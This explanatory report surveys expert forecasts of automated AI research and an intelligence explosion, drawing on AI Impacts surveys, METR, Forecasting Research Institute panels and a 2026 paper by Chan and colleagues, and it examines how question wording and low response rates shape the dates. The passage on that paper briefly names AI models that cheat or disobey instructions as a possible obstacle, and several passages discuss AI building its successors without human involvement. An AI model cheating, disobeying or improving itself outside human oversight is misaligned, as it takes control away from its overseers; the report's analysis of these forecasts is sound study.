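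Even the latest answers are old for this field. The researchers gave them two months before Anthropic released Claude Code.

The 2042 date is for high-level machine intelligence, not for automated AI research. The blogger thezvi stresses in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" includes physical work, which makes the bar very high. An AI that could do all the work of an AI company but couldn't repair a roof would not meet it. The feedback loop could therefore run without people long before high-level machine intelligence exists.

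### Whether an explosion would follow

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked researchers how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

The 2016 answers, which appear in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), were spread almost evenly:

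| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half of the researchers gave the argument about an even chance or better of being correct. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* gives a figure of 53% for 2023. If that figure includes the "about even" answers, as it probably does, opinion hardly changed in seven years, although the expected date of high-level machine intelligence became 14 years earlier.

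The researchers judged an argument about what could happen once AI does nearly all research, but the Future of Life Institute presents the 53% as the share who thought an intelligence explosion likely. A researcher could find the argument convincing and still expect people to be doing research for another century.

Researchers also answered two questions about what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived. In 2016, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of its arrival, and an 80% chance within 30 years. In 2022, the median researcher gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of its arrival.

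These answers can be combined with the latest date. If there is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, and a 60% chance of vastly better machines within 30 years after that, the chance of vastly better machines by 2072 is at least 30%. The calculation mixes medians from different groups, so it is only a rough guide to what researchers as a whole believe.

### Forecasts of automation and acceleration

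In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, was 8%. METR has since measured a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, which makes the 8% look low, but that measurement is uncertain and covers only one company.

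In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. Cunningham and colleagues call a similar condition "R&D automatability", in which AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. They note that companies might still employ people at that point because of regulation or slow adoption.

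Clark's figure is the probability that AI research is automated by the end of 2028, not the probability of an explosion. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress once AI does the research. If both estimates are right, there is about a 30% chance that automation arrives by the end of 2028 and is followed by self-sustaining acceleration in software. The size of the resulting gap would depend on when the acceleration stopped.

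*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September, was the most prominent statement of 2026. Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress happening within months or less. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), they think AI will probably automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They also cite projections that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take months.

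Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that in some of the paper's models, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's progress would take roughly five weeks. This estimate assumes that nothing gets in the way. Chan and colleagues name several possible obstacles, including shortages of data and computing power, training runs of three months or more, and AI models that cheat or disobey instructions. They think the intelligence explosion has not begun, but that the newest systems are probably approaching the point where it could.

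If AI research became fully automated at the end of 2028 and the tenfold figure was right, progress would be ten times as fast by the middle of 2030. The probability of this scenario depends on both assumptions. OpenAI plans to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, but this doesn't establish how probable the scenario is, because a company can set a target it has only a modest chance of meeting.

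*Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave an average chance of 23% to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. They gave an average chance of 28% to a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant. A reader has argued that this summary misreports the answers to the question, so the percentages may not mean what they appear to.

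In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI when recursive self-improvement would exist. Cybernews defined it as an AI that contributes to a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% said that it already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years and 2.9% said it would never exist. With so few respondents, the 26.2% would have a margin of error of about 8 points even in a random sample.

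News reports can make forecasts sound earlier than they are. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. An expert who considers 2027 possible may still think 2035 more likely.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts asks specialists about full automation in two ways. In the 2024 edition of its survey, the forecast probability reached 50% in 2042 for machines that can do every task, but only in 2098 for machines that can do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 56 years later. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the difference is so large.

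The instructions rule out some obvious explanations. They tell respondents to consider what is feasible, not what society adopts, and to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. People may find it easier to imagine a machine doing any task than one replacing every surgeon and teacher they can think of.

The method of combining answers also matters. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* analyses the 2023 answers again and gives three sets of dates:

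| What the forecast combines | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about tasks, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Answers about occupations, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both kinds of answer, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The press has mostly reported the first row. The new method moves the 50% date back by 26 years using the same answers from researchers. Even in the first row, the 20% and 80% dates are 79 years apart, so the 50% date alone doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is.

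Some questions are less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of a 2023 question about human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI produced similar answers. The median was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. In the 2024 survey, the median answer to the general question was 10%.

Comparing editions that used the same question is therefore safer than relying on any single date. The comparison shows that researchers now expect human-level machines considerably sooner than they used to, but the surveys cannot establish whether they expect them in the 2040s or the 2090s.

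### Who answers, and what they might gain

Low response rates are another problem, with only 15% of those invited replying to the 2023 edition. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that researchers who don't worry about AI were probably less likely to open the survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to reduce this bias and measure how much remained. Such checks can compare the careers of people who replied and people who didn't, but not their opinions.

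The 2024 response rate was about 10%, so if half of the respondents agree with a statement, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The true share is surely much closer to half, because people answer or ignore surveys for many reasons that have nothing to do with their views on AI.

The surveys could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But AI Impacts chose whom to invite to the 2024 survey from conferences where the leading AI companies now publish less, so it probably included too few of their researchers. These researchers can see unreleased models and may have good reasons to expect faster progress. The companies' leaders also expect far more progress than the median expert on the Forecasting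 Research Institute's panel.

AI companies have a commercial interest in predicting that they will soon automate their own research, because the prospect can help them attract investors and staff. Clark's forecast deserves some skepticism for this reason, but it shouldn't be dismissed, because he also knows more about Anthropic's systems than any outsider. The commercial interest is harder to see in the paper by Chan and colleagues, who speak for themselves and not for their employers. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does and to accept independent auditors on site, and both measures would burden the companies.

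The paper's tenfold figure also shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the software explosion models discussed earlier, because Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who co-wrote the paper, built or used several of those models.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. They disagreed about when recursive improvement would happen and whether an intelligence explosion was possible at all.

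### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts have been too optimistic. Good guessed in 1962 that explosive progress would begin in 1978. Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By Anthropic's own count, the share in its main codebase was just over 80% in May 2026. Amodei correctly predicted that the share would rise very quickly, but his date was too early.

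Surveyed researchers have more often predicted AI milestones too late than too early. In 2016, they expected AI to write high-school essays as well as people by 2026, but ChatGPT was already writing passable ones in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 50% chance that AI could download and fine-tune a large language model on its own by 2028. AI agents were doing comparable work in Anthropic's experiments by mid-2026.

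In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Dwarkesh Patel says a language model has now solved one, about 14 years before that date. If he is right, this single success would not show that 30% was unreasonable, but it would be evidence in favour of the more optimistic group.

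In every new edition of the AI Impacts survey, the date by which researchers give high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing has moved earlier, by 19 years in total. Good forecasters should sometimes move a date later and sometimes earlier as they learn more. The repeated shift in one direction suggests that researchers have been slow to take account of progress, although the people answering also changed between editions.

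Specialists have done better on at least one short-term question about AI research. Before their test of open-ended research, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their co-authors how likely an agent was to write a paper that the original researchers would at least weakly accept. Seven gave 30% or less, four gave 40% to 60%, and one gave 95%. The test produced two papers, and neither met that standard. Seven of the 12 had also expected poor creativity or judgement to be the main cause of any failure, close to what Kirgis and colleagues concluded. Two papers are too few to judge how accurate the probabilities were, and the forecasters were members of the team.

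All of these results concern what AI can do, and forecasters who predict that well may still be poor at predicting how much AI will accelerate research. METR asked about acceleration directly in its pilot, but the deadline is not until 2029.
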